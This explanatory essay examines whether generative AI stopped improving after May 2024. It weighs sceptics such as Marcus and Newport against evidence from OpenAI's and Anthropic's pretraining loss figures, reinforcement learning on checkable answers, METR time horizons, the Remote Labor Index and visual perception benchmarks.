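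He thought the laboratories would probably find something new. He said language models in effect skim a maths textbook once, while a student reads a few pages, talks them over, tries the exercises and tries again after failing. Training models to study as the student does might get much more out of the same book. He also pointed to AlphaGo, which first imitated human experts at the board game Go and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself.

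The comparison with AlphaGo is encouraging but incomplete, because the rules of Go determine who has won and most questions have no equivalent way to check an answer. Aschenbrenner had little public evidence because the companies kept their results secret, and he acknowledged "a very real chance things stall out". At about the same time, Villalobos and colleagues noted that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as maths and coding, although they too expected the search for substitutes to succeed.

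Scott Alexander had already defended scaling against Marcus on the blog Astral Codex Ten before GPT-4 came out. Marcus had listed mistakes by GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence that the approach was a dead end. Alexander replied that GPT-3 made fewer of them than GPT-2, and that Marcus could not name a kind of problem that larger models would never solve. This is a good answer to someone who infers a permanent limit from present failures, but it does not address an argument about the supply of data. Alexander also called himself "close to 50-50" on whether scaling up pattern-matching would be enough to produce human-like reasoning.

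None of these three was replying to the video or the paper. Patel and Alexander wrote before either came out, and Aschenbrenner's section on data deals with the general shortage of text. The people who replied directly to the video were mostly forum commenters, such as the one on LessWrong who put more hope in models that check their own work.

That kind of checking, and the training that Believer described, work best where a computer can tell whether an answer is right. For example, it can run a program to see whether it works, or verify a formal proof line by line. Epoch AI later found that capabilities had accelerated on most of its measures around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. But a model can't work out what a wormsnake looks like by reasoning for longer, so somebody still has to supply pictures of the rare concepts in the paper.

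## Did generative AI stop improving after May 2024?

No, models improved a great deal, and on several measures they improved faster than before. But for about a year from late 2024, the prediction of a plateau looked much stronger than it does now. It was partly right, because OpenAI made very little progress with pretraining until 2026.

### The disappointments of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Soon afterwards Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and welcomed some scepticism about them. In *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, the investment firm Foundation Capital put the technology giants' planned investments at more than $1 trillion by 2027, all on the assumption that scaling would keep working.

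Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until earlier that year, explained the doubts in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, where Udandarao and colleagues also presented their paper. He said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but the internet's supply of training data does not. He did not expect progress to end with it, and named synthetic data and longer reasoning among the possible successors.

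Gary Marcus (2025) was harsher. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, an essay for Fortune, he wrote that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars in a mistaken premise. One of his examples was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 15 times the computing power of its predecessor but still invented facts and couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle. Under the 2020 scaling law, a 15-fold increase in computing power lowers the loss by only about 13%. Grok 3's errors were therefore weak evidence that the law had broken down, though they were good evidence against predictions that the model would be a dramatic improvement.

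Later that month OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes the Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in August. Each earlier GPT release had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 was not, so its lukewarm reception can't show what a model 100 times larger would have achieved.

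The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport took GPT-5 as a sign that AI might not get much better for a while. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his New Yorker article, he compares pretraining to building a car and later training to souping it up, with GPT-3 as a sedan and GPT-4 as a sports car. When larger pretraining runs stopped producing better models, he argues, the companies began tuning the ones they had, which raised benchmark scores without the large practical gains of earlier years.

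In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that allow a check on this story. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and disclosed OpenAI's own record. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A model that has read the first three words assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next one. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the i-th token of a test text, the loss over N tokens is

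$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI's test text was code from its own systems that it had kept out of the training data.

On this measure, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ, though they were released almost three years apart. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. So Newport was largely right about pretraining at OpenAI. Raschka cites the same figures to support his view that pretraining never plateaued, but they support it much better for 2026 than for earlier years.

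The flat stretch may partly reflect how the loss was measured. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, so the loss can stay level while the model improves. Mowshowitz says the figures may not correct for this, and notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

Anthropic's loss curve, which the company published in December 2026, also suggests that AI companies had not simply run out of web text. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A general shortage of text should have held back both companies.

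### Training on answers that a computer can check

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of that training uses maths problems with known answers and programs that a computer can test, so people don't have to write out worked solutions.

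DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem many times. A checker gives each attempt a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its score $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it scores about +3.9, so a rare success changes the model more. If all 16 fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

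The model must therefore be able to solve a problem occasionally before this training can help. That initial ability comes from pretraining, so Raschka considers pretraining the foundation for the later gains. The method also needs suitable problems and a checker that the model can't exploit. But it removes the need for more human examples of each skill, and the argument for a plateau depended on that need being unavoidable.

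OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Tracking only that loss would therefore have missed most of the progress in 2025.

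Broader measures of progress sped up at about this time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR originally found that this doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports an update based on models from 2024 and 2025, when progress was supposedly levelling off. In that update, the doubling time was about three and a half months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

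Epoch AI says the cause of the acceleration is hard to isolate because, within the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, having models write out their reasoning and devoting more computing power to each answer. One of its four measures, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions. If so, the gains depend a good deal on what developers choose to train for.

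The blogger nostalgebraist examined progress at individual companies in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The rate of improvement on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024. For Anthropic's models, it didn't double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the second jump is not a sign that progress keeps accelerating.

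### Paid work and falling loss

In February 2025, Marcus objected that developers of reasoning models all demonstrated them on maths and coding, where they could produce huge amounts of verified data. He thought the approach was unlikely to work in the "open-ended real world". The approach did remain strongest in maths and coding. TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2026* (2026), a podcast episode with Raschka, discusses how central checkable rewards had become in both areas and where the methods still fell short.

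Newport had complained that higher benchmark scores did not make models more useful. A much harder test of that objection is the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects that somebody had paid for, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. An AI agent passes a project if its work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, more than sixteen times the earlier rate.

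The best model still can't complete most of the projects. A client who needed every job done properly would have to check all of them, and the 41.3% figure doesn't measure how much time using the model would save. But such a rise is hard to reconcile with a plateau, or with Marcus's description of the industry as making "mild improvements".

Progress in pretraining also sped up again. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll gives METR's later range as four to ten times.

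The cause is disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation for the timing. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released a model that combined two years of research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model in similar terms. OpenAI could then quickly use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, part of the steep line is catching up, and extending it far into the future would be a mistake. The toy explanation that AI is now speeding up its own development would suggest that the line can be extended, but a handful of models from one company is too few to tell which explanation is right.

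Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote about the poor returns to scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The capability indexes of METR and Epoch AI show no matching jump in 2026. According to Techkoll's summary, three METR researchers have suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and improving that skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from this skill before 2026 and more from pretraining since, in which case the indexes would have kept rising at a similar rate throughout.

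That rate was still high. In METR's November 2026 capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

Improving the quality of training data also helped. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets cut the computing power needed to reach the same test results by a factor of 12, while newer model designs and training techniques cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The training runs were tiny and the test questions fairly easy, so the balance may be different for the largest models. Still, the experiment suggests that there was plenty of room to improve the quality of datasets when people began to worry about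 their size.

Sutskever had not changed his mind about scaling. In a November 2025 interview, summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted a new age of research would follow. He said that making models another 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. He has raised $3 billion for his own company. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and treats that prediction as more of a hunch.

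### Mugs, neon signs and other easy questions

Progress has been much more uneven in visual perception, the subject of the paper behind the video. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question was how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A second benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

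The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. Individual human testers scored lower, at 90.8%, on the original questions from which the team wrote the variants. To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right four times in a row, or 16 correct answers altogether. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure. A model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes at random would average only about 61%, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions.

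Marcus's complaint about unreliability and absurd errors has therefore held up better than his account of progress. But the test exaggerates the problem, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Pictures also accompany 58% of the questions, so a large share of visual errors is to be expected.

These failures also don't confirm the paper's result on rare concepts. Coffee mugs are very common on the web, so a model that miscounts them isn't failing because it saw too few examples of mugs. Longer reasoning does little to help with either these failures or rare concepts.

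### Pound's later videos

Mike Pound returned to the subject in Computerphile's *DeepSeek is a Game Changer for AI* on 28 January 2025. In the video's description, Computerphile presents DeepSeek's model as openly released and needing "far less hardware and investment", and links to the technical paper on R1. Eight months after asking whether generative AI had peaked, the channel was covering one of the methods that would keep it improving. Lower costs also matter to the first video's argument, because a steep data curve is less of an obstacle when each training run is cheaper.

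David Bombal's technology channel used a more sceptical title, *Will LLMs Will Be Replaced By Better Models?*, for an interview with Pound. Bombal advertised it as a "reality check" for 2026 in which they would discuss "why the scaling laws are plateauing". Pound's own position may be milder than this wording, as it was milder than the title of the Computerphile video in 2024.

The phrase fits OpenAI's pretraining loss figures well up to the end of 2025, though Pound's interviewer had no access to them at the time, but it does not fit the figures from February 2026 onwards. It was already wrong about what the models could do in 2025, when METR's time horizons were doubling every three and a half months.
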